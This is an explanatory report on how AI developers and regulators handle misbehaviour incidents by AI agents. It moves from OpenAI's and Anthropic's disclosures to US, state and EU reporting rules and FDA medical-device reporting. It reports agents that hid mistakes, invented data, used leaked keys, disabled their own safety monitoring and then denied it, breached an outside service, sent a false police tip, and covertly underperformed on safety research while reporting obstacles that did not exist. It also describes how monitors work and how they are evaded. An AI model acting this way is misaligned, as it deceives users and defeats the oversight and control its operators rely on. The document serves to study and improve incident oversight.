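- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes from users. Some of them also concerned inventing missing data.
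- A model looking for a Californian county's earnings figures searched public code for access keys that people had exposed by accident, and used one without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and named the source it had failed to reach.
- A model had correctly worked out which lakes were larger than a certain size. Asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.
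- Agents in separate training tasks used Artifactory as a message board.
- Agents working together on a spreadsheet shared it through a public website, although their instructions limited them to local files.

In the lake case, the answer was right but the citation was worthless. A link shows that a page exists, but a careful reader of an agent's work should also check who posted the page.

Users can learn more from the six reports about the kinds of failure to look for. But as OpenAI itself warned, the reports do not show how common those failures are. Twenty-seven altered summaries could be a large or tiny share of those it checked. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also said the six were an initial set that did not cover every case it knew of or the full range of severity.

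None of the first four cases would have met the new targets. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates OpenAI's discovery of the altered Astra summaries to 9 August, 38 days before publication. That is about 27 business days, more than twice the longer target. OpenAI discovered the Sol summaries 69 days before publishing them, and the access key and lake cases 114 days before. OpenAI says it used to wait until it could combine several findings in one report or include them in the document for a new model. The six reports therefore show how slow the old practice was, but it will take later reports to tell whether the new one is faster.

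### Who decides what to publish

Any employee can raise a case, but, as ITPro points out, OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to make it public. Appeals go to senior leaders, and according to Reuters, the company's leaders had kept the wiki episode quiet. They could do the same with a similar case unless the framework changes how they judge it.

A related weakness is that the slowest track has no deadline. OpenAI may take longest to publish cases that involve other companies, which are the ones outsiders most need to know about. Extra time can be justified, for example to let a victim fix a security flaw before anyone describes it, but OpenAI can still disclose a complex case early. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this track, and OpenAI published a first account of it two days after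 its alert. OpenAI could set a deadline for the first notice and leave only the full report without one.

Outsiders can roughly estimate how much OpenAI leaves out of its reports. Suppose researchers independently find 20 incidents in a year, and OpenAI had already reported 5 of them. OpenAI is then probably reporting about a quarter of the incidents outsiders can find. This estimate wouldn't cover incidents that left no trace outside the company, but it would be more informative than a count of OpenAI's reports, which may rise because its models behave worse or because the company is more open. Global News notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people made them public.

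OpenAI has a good case for publishing before it has a fix. Other developers may see the same behaviour as their models become more capable, and can look for it sooner if they know about it. OpenAI also argues that decisions about the pace of AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI is working on ways to report such cases to the US government and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

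The usual objection to early publication, that describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, comes from computer security and is weaker for most of the six cases. Knowing that a model cites its own uploads, for example, helps users more than criminals. The objection still applies when a report would reveal a hole in another company's system, which OpenAI's exception for security obligations covers.

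An early report can also mislead, because its readers may settle on an explanation before the developer has one.

### Reports published since

OpenAI has continued to publish incident reports. In October it reported two cases in which agents had weakened the system that monitors them, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes. On 3 October an employee asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build some tests and told it not to send any messages about the task. The agent treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. On 6 October an Astra agent that was moving a program to a new system removed the monitoring and then told the user it had not.

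OpenAI had published the report by 21 October, when ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) covered it. That was at most 18 days after one event and 15 days after the other, much faster than for the September cases. OpenAI admitted that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". In this case it kept its promise to publish early, although the affected systems were its own and it did not have to consult any other company.

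thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a later report on Astra's safety research. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. They then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

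Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extreme risk from AI, took this as a sign that developers do not understand their models and should back off. Marcus Williams, who was involved in the work, wrote that there was no evidence of strategy. He thought Astra might find such tasks suspect and prefer not to refuse openly. The extra effect of "be careful" fits his explanation but does not rule out worse ones. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by waiting until it knew the answer, but other developers would meanwhile have kept using models for safety research without knowing to check for this behavior.

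OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, and in most sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. People found the behaviour by looking at the work. This is a strong argument for letting any employee flag a case, and it may become stronger. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the safety document for OpenAI's next models, quotes the company as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. Both new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. OpenAI released them after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Engadget, had reportedly shown more deception than earlier models in internal tests.

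### Three delays

People who complain that a developer was slow to report an incident may mean any of three delays: from the event to its detection, from detection to notifying those affected, or from that notice to publication. It helps to measure these separately because different people can shorten each one.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. This happened during an automated test on randomly chosen websites. According to Reporter.gr's Greek news report *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out filling in forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description,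 and left the name and contact fields empty. The police system marked the message as spam, and no investigator received it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and stopped the test. It told the police in the week of 5 October. It published its account on Friday 9 October, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* (Konnath, 2026).

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
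|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 8 days (11 to 19 July) | 1 day | 1 day |
| False police tip | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 7 to 11 days | 0 to 4 days |

The detection and notification times for the breach depend on what counts as detection. On 19 July OpenAI knew only that something was wrong in its own systems. If detection means realising that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it took nine days, and OpenAI gave notice the same day. About 55 days passed between the first known warning, the sighting in late May, and the notice. That figure measures the failure to escalate, since in May there was no breach to report. Hugging Face told its users about the attack five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

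A third case, the access to Australian Medicare data, cannot be split into the same three delays. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in September for an agent's hacking of an Australian health data portal, the first known case of an agent exploiting a government website. The date of the apology does not show when the access happened, when it was discovered or when the Australian authorities were notified.

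The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Immediate disclosure addresses only the delay after detection, and would have shortened the wait by at most 11 days, because 72 of the 83 days between the false tip and its publication passed before Anthropic knew about it. Detection took even longer in the lake case at OpenAI, which discovered the upload about seven months after it apparently took place in October 2025.

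Only better searching, not targets such as OpenAI's six and 12 business days, can shorten the time it takes to notice a case. Anthropic has built tools that automatically detect and block this kind of behaviour, has restricted some of its models' internet access during tests, and plans to report more cases as it finds them. The same disclosures included 20 incomplete visa applications that its agents had submitted through a US State Department website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian news report. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved but did not name them publicly, though the police in Philadelphia identified themselves.

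A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident also gives it a reason not to look very hard, because it must quickly report any embarrassing cases it finds in its old logs but has no deadline for those it never discovers. If reports always gave the dates of both the event and its discovery, outsiders could at least see which developers take months to notice what their agents have done.

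## The US incident practices of October 2026 and the legal deadlines

OpenAI wrote its disclosure framework for itself and can change it at any time. Governments have started to write rules for all developers. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten detailed but voluntary practices for handling incidents. Laws in California, New York and the European Union set binding deadlines, but they cover few of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026.

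*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a joint publication of the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents can use it too.

### Control incidents and near misses

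The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one.

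"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. For example, the invented museum agent was supposed to save its catalogue corrections as drafts. If it publishes 300 of them to finish the job faster, that is a control incident. If the website blocks the attempt, it is a near miss. If the agent publishes them because someone hid an instruction in a document it read, an attack called prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed and don't count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

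An agent that exceeds its limits by itself may need different training, while one that follows a hidden instruction needs protection from hostile text. But on the first morning the museum's staff see only 300 published entries and cannot tell which happened. It would be safer to treat the event as a possible control incident until somebody has read the logs.

The definition also treats the AI system as the source of an incident, whereas computer security usually treats a system or its information as the target. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) illustrates the difference with Anthropic's visa applications. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form and submitted it. Nobody had hacked anything, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised,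 but the model had gone beyond its task.

The definition still excludes many serious failures. If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller, for example, the error doesn't count because no control was broken. NIST plans to cover more of these cases when it updates its general guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

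### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages:

- Prepare (practices 1 and 2). Developers give each agent only the access its task needs, tell it the limits of the task and build ways to stop it quickly. They also agree on severity scores, run drills and open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents.
- Detect (3 and 4). They monitor the agent's reasoning and actions along with the machines and networks it uses. They also test the monitors, keep agents away from the logs and plant "canaries", which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not be.
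- Respond (5 and 6). They preserve and analyse evidence, stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any passwords or keys the agents obtained.
- Recover (7). They rebuild from versions known to be clean and check the safeguards before they let agents work again.
- Report (8, 9 and 10). They tell the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

Much of this is ordinary computer security. The Russian news report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) describes the document as a checklist of existing methods. A developer following it would still have to add several things to a typical deployment pipeline.

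The US agencies do not yet provide a severity scale for incidents, and they list severity scores as future work. They suggest that severity depends on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had no severity score agreed in advance, so they had to judge for themselves how serious the agents' activity was, and they let the hacking test continue.

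The way a scale combines ratings can determine whether a test is paused. Suppose staff rate the agent's actions and their impact separately from 0 to 3, and must pause any test that scores 3. The June activity might get 3 for actions, because agents were moving through a network without permission, and 0 for impact outside the company. The test would continue if the score were the average of the two ratings, 1.5, but would be paused if the score were the higher one. Near misses by definition have little impact, so a scale based on averages would usually put them near the bottom of the queue.

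The practices also discourage quick repairs that destroy evidence. According to the National Law Review, developers should preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions, the environment in which it ran, network logs, and actions that a safeguard rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. Humans should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps check them should come from a different family, presumably because related models may miss the same things.

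The agencies want developers to find the root cause of an incident as well as fix the flaw the agent used. Their voluntary reports to the government should explain why the agent acted without permission. A report that covered only the flaw in Artifactory, the service through which OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, would not meet this standard.

Before a restart, staff should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. They then record the decision and the remaining risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, training, tests or deployments should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies leave those leaders to decide how much risk is acceptable.

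OpenAI's restart of 7 July shows the limits of replaying an incident. With the known flaws repaired, the old route would probably have failed in a replay, which would have reassured staff, but the agents soon found another route. To foresee this, staff would have needed to test variations on the incident or understand that the agents would keep looking for a way out.

The least familiar requirement is for procedures to recover from incidents during training. The agencies ask that these procedures neither reinforce the model's misbehaviour nor make it harder to detect later. For example, a monitor might find that a model has written in its reasoning that it will bypass a control. If engineers resume training without correcting the reward, the model may learn that bypassing controls is rewarded. If they penalise it for writing down the plan, it may learn to bypass the control without mentioning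 it.

### Reports to victims, government and the public

Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including companies whose systems it used only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. After meeting their legal duties, developers can voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the NSA and to CAISSI, NIST's centre for advanced AI. The agencies also recommend publishing details as soon as feasible, where appropriate.

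An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the NIST document neglects the outsiders who get hurt. By his count, four AI companies disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or testing an advanced agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. As examples of how long victims waited, he says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of the country's Medicare portal, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

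His criticism is fair about advice to victims. The document gives little guidance to an organisation that finds a strange agent in its systems. He suggests, for instance, that the organisation keep its own logs where no agent can alter them. But developers who follow the practices would notify victims and have a channel for hearing from them. If AI companies had offered such channels in July, Hugging Face could have asked each of them whether the agent that attacked it was theirs.

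### What an incident record must hold

Investigators can answer these questions only if someone kept the right records before the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection) and errors in the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools.

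In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian add the human decisions. They propose a chronological record, built so that tampering shows, which links each technical change to the people who approved it or waived a requirement. In the museum's case, a usable record would hold:

- The version of the model and of everything around it, including the system prompt, the settings and the harness.
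- A change log showing what staff altered, when, who approved it and which tests they skipped.
- Activity records with times, covering the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and any action that a safeguard blocked.
- The tools and permissions the agent had, and the accounts it could use.
- The context: the curator's instructions, the documents the agent read, and whether this was a test or real work.

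If the change log shows that an engineer gave the agent publishing rights that afternoon, the fault may be in the permissions. If a donor's letter contains a hidden command to publish, someone has attacked the museum. The agent's written reasoning might instead show that it took "save as drafts" to apply only to the first batch. Without these records, the 300 entries would be consistent with any of the three explanations.

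A log of warnings and who overruled them could also have settled whether OpenAI's staff had identified the flattery problem before the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

Usually no single company has the whole record. The business that deploys an agent knows the agent's instructions, the model's developer knows what changed in the model, and a cloud company may hold the network logs. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 incident workshop therefore wanted incident reports to follow common formats and contracts to require suppliers to give notice of incidents. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides from the workshop, suggests linking incident reports to public registers of AI systems so that people can trace a system's history. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to examine how logging should change and may revise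 its guidance on managing logs.

Keeping these records can conflict with privacy law, which often requires companies to collect less data and delete it sooner. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile those duties with the new practices before an incident happens. One compromise is to delete detailed logs after a short period unless someone opens an investigation, but the period must be long enough for the company to notice an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the police, so logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then.

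### The binding deadlines

The binding rules are simpler than the practices and cover fewer events. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must comply with the act another way.

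Articles 72 and 73 of the act cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring their systems after sale, following a written plan, and Article 73 requires them to report incidents. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

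| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; if danger is imminent, an authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
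| EU code for general-purpose models | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 72 | None; monitoring is continuous | None | The provider's own files, which authorities can inspect | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
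| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other cases | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |

A first report can be short. Under the EU code, developers send an update at least every four weeks while a case is open and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 also lets a provider start with an incomplete report. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Before retraining a faulty model, a developer should therefore save a copy and check whether it has to notify anyone.

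More deadlines may follow. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

### One breach under five sets of rules

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI notes. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

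- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt in the breach. An unsupervised cyberattack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out can count as a catastrophic risk under the law, but only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The breach was far too small to qualify. Only the fourth definition leaves much room for argument, because agents had evaded OpenAI's controls in a test that was not meant to provoke deception. But a regulator would still have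 to show both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The next table compares the breach with one of the earlier warnings and with an invented, worse version.

| Rule | 8 May: an agent tries and fails to reach the internet | July: agents break into Hugging Face | Invented: the breach shuts down a hospital and a patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practices (voluntary) | Near miss | Control incident | Control incident of higher severity |
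| California | No report | No report, according to officials | Report within 15 days |
| New York, if already in force | No report | Probably no report | Report within 72 hours |
| EU code | No report | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days, or 2 if the disruption is irreversible |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No report | No report; not a high-risk system | No report; not a high-risk system |

New York's result is similar to California's because New York rewrote its act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe. Its five-day reporting period would have started on 20 July, when it found evidence that its agents were responsible.

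OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public well before any of these deadlines, so shorter deadlines would have made little difference to the July disclosure. A duty to report near misses, which no law in the table contains, might have made more difference, because it would have given someone a reason to collect the signs from May and June.

### Candid reports and the courts

When a developer investigates an incident well, the resulting report could be used against it. A candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use these facts to establish what the company knew and when.

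Lawyers' standard remedy is to have a lawyer direct the investigation so that some of the findings may be privileged, meaning that a court cannot demand them. The National Law Review recommends this where appropriate and notes that the US practices do not address privilege. The remedy can work against the practices, because companies may share less with victims and other developers for fear of losing the protection. The Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026) also warns that Congress generally does not accept that such privileges restrict its inquiries, and that investigators may later compare what a company told regulators, customers and Congress.

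GovAI proposes to pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. To illustrate the case for them with invented numbers, suppose a developer finds an incident that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering. Reporting it would cost the company $5 million in fines and claims, and being caught hiding it would cost $20 million. Hiding it then has an expected cost of $4 million, so a company that cares only about money would not report it. If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $3 million, reporting would be cheaper than hiding. Reporting would also be cheaper without a safe harbour if the chance of discovery rose to 30%, because the expected cost of hiding the incident would then be $6 million.

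So better detection by outsiders can partly substitute for legal protection. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it, which would make discovery more likely.

Safe harbours can protect companies that deserve punishment. A developer might ignore basic security, file a report after each break-in and leave its victims to bear the losses. The US aviation scheme limits this danger by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days. AI regulators could copy those limits. They could also protect only the report itself, so that victims could still obtain the underlying logs in court and claim compensation.

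Most of GovAI's other proposals would make the reports more useful. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The law would specify which data developers must preserve, and developers would have to plan repairs, show that they had made them and share what they learned.

If the medical estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event held for AI, the roughly 30 disclosed incidents would mean as many as 9,000 near-miss reports in about four months. Regulators would probably need to ask for individual reports only on the serious near misses and accept summaries of the rest.

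GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI had limited the outside review of the Hugging Face breach to one week in July. If the law required independent investigations, someone other than the company would set their scope. This would matter most for questions on which the developer's interests differ from the public's, such as who saw a warning and let the work continue. Independent investigations would also make safe harbours easier to defend, because a company could not use its own report to establish the official version of events.

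### The White House process

The US government has asked for incident reports but has not settled how to collect them. At the end of September 2026, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that Anthropic's visa applications prompted its first action. According to Hoefer, the task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm.

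Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. It put Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days are counted from the meeting, they end on 12 February 2027.

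According to an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg, officials at a November meeting urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays the Bloomberg story in Arabic. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* covers the administration's public statement about a meeting on 12 November. The statement mentions legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and reports progress on national standards for AI developers' incident reports.

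It is therefore unclear whom any protection would cover. Even if federal agencies promised protection, private parties could still sue and state prosecutors could still act. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. The task force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which had been preparing possible legal action against AI companies, so a cautious company might want the promise in writing before it reports anything.

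A company might also wonder who will read a voluntary report. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at CAISSI, which receives such reports, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers may be less willing to describe a near miss to technical experts if they think their account will reach the officials who threatened them in October.

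On 3 December the task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the president. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have a board committee review their compliance. CNA's list of deadlines includes none for the reporting process that Michael was designing.

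## Medical AI: adverse event reports and updates approved in advance

The White House task force is still designing a way for AI companies to report incidents, but makers of AI medical devices already have to report them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, under a 1995 regulation. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices with AI functions.

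Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve some updates in advance. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can describe the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A fault that a hospital notices could in principle lead to a tested update within months, but the reports on AI devices are often too poor to prompt one.

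### What manufacturers must report

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries connected with their devices. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, but it falls to five days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers and hospitals that use the devices also have reporting duties, while individual clinicians and patients report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

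The malfunction rule makes some near misses reportable, unlike the Californian, New York and EU rules for frontier models. For example, two reports in MAUDE describe software that failed to pass emergency alerts from patients' monitors to the right staff. No patient was seriously harmed, but one might have been if the software had failed again.

### What an approved plan contains

The FDA calls the advance agreement a predetermined change control plan. It issued its current advice on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. In that document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends a plan with three parts, which the FDA's edition of December 2024, under the same title, explains in detail:

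- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It also covers how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out the method for each change: where the data will come from, how engineers will retrain the model, which tests it must pass and with what scores, and how the manufacturer will release the update and tell users.
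- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA wants a short list of specific changes, each tied to its own test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients the device already serves. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission.

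An authorised plan is legally binding, although the guidance is only advice. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. To lower a test threshold, the manufacturer has to ask the FDA to review a new plan.

A plan permits changes but does not require the manufacturer to make one after an adverse event report. The pressure to act comes from the FDA's separate quality rules, which include requirements for correcting faults and preventing them from recurring.

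### From a missed feeding tube to an update

The FDA's example scenarios include software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. The following case uses a product of that type, but the events and numbers are invented.

The software examines adults' chest X-rays and flags feeding tubes that may have gone into a lung instead of the stomach, so that a radiologist looks at those images first. In tests before authorisation, it caught 95% of misplaced tubes. In March, a hospital starts using a new make of portable X-ray machine, and the software fails to flag a tube in a patient's lung. A radiologist notices the misplaced tube before anyone starts the feed.

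Liquid food in a lung can kill, so the manufacturer treats the near miss as a malfunction and reports it within 30 days. Its engineers collect more images from the new machine and find that the software catches only 80% of the misplaced tubes in them. The root cause is the way the machine sharpens its images, which was absent from the training data. The manufacturer warns hospitals not to rely on the software for images from this machine.

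The authorised plan allows retraining to support more makes of X-ray machine. Its protocol requires test images from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and sets these thresholds:

| Test | Threshold | Old version | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes caught, earlier machines | At least 94% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| Misplaced tubes caught, new machine | At least 92% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
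| Correctly placed tubes flagged by mistake | At most 10% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

The first retrained version reads images from the new machine well but does worse than before on images from earlier machines, which most hospitals still use. Under the plan, the manufacturer cannot release this version because it falls below the threshold. Without a fixed threshold, the manufacturer might have decided that 92% was close enough. The engineers retrain with a better mix of images, and the new version passes a test on a fresh set.

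The number of test images matters as much as the threshold. With only 50 images of misplaced tubes from the new machine, a version whose true detection rate is 88% has a 27% chance of scoring 92% or more. With 200 images, the chance is about 5%.

The manufacturer then has to tell clinicians. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the change, the data behind it and how the device now performs, and explain how users will learn about updates, for instance through a version history. In this example, a good notice would give the new detection rate for the new machine (94%, up from 80%), the unchanged rate for the other machines (95%) and the small rise in false alarms. A radiologist who had stopped relying on the software for the new machine could then start using it there again, without changing how much they trust it on the others. But even if the notice is accurate, clinicians may not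 read it or change how they work.

If the missed tube had been in a child, the manufacturer could not have retrained the model on children's X-rays under this plan, because the device is for adults. It would probably have needed a new submission. So a plan speeds up repairs only for problems that the manufacturer largely foresaw.

### Where the reports come from

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports), and the other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which people use at home with a phone app (275). The four product codes with the most reports make up 82% of the total. The article's claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports contradicts its own table.

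A product can have many reports without being unusually dangerous. It may have more users, and Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting than others. Nobody can compare the devices' safety without figures for how much people use each one.

The categories on the form are also unreliable. Of the 943 reports, 91% are categorized as malfunctions and only two as deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. According to the written accounts, neither death had anything to do with the device. One injury report concerns a false negative on a heart test, which the manufacturer later traced to an analyst's mistake. Many of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips. Manufacturers should still be slow to dismiss reports of user error, because if many people use expired strips, the app could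 check the date.

None of the reports gives the location of the event. 32% have no date for it and 30% do not state the reporter's occupation, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. Location is especially important for AI, which may work well at one hospital and badly at another. It will matter more if manufacturers use plans that allow different versions at different hospitals, because engineers would then need the location to know which version had failed.

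Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps afterwards. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to help its staff look for the fault, and in another that the user had not replied to several messages. Outside researchers also cannot tell from device codes which products use AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that many records had to be screened by hand after automated text analysis proved too inaccurate.

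### Failures that no single report shows

Even with better forms, reports would still miss some of the most important faults. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, since an 80% prediction should be wrong one time in five. The maker of the feeding tube software could have used a similar argument to avoid reporting the missed tube, because software that catches 95% of misplaced tubes will miss 5% even when it is working as authorised.

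The same difficulty affects drift, in which a device becomes less accurate because its surroundings change. The mix of patients may shift, or the relationship between their symptoms and the disease may change. Suppose software that normally misses 5% of tumours starts to miss 10%. A hospital that sees 40 tumours a year should expect four misses instead of two. But software working normally would also miss four or more by chance in about one year in seven, so the hospital could easily overlook the change. Fifty such hospitals together would expect 200 misses instead of 100, a difference far too large to be chance. Someone has to combine their results to see it, because doctors have little reason to report any one miss as a malfunction.

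An average can hide poor performance in one group of patients. If software catches 92% of cases among 900 patients and 72% among another 100, its overall rate is 90%. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer tool that judges moles by their contrast with the surrounding skin and therefore gives paler patients more false alarms. Each false alarm would look like an ordinary error until someone compared the rates between groups.

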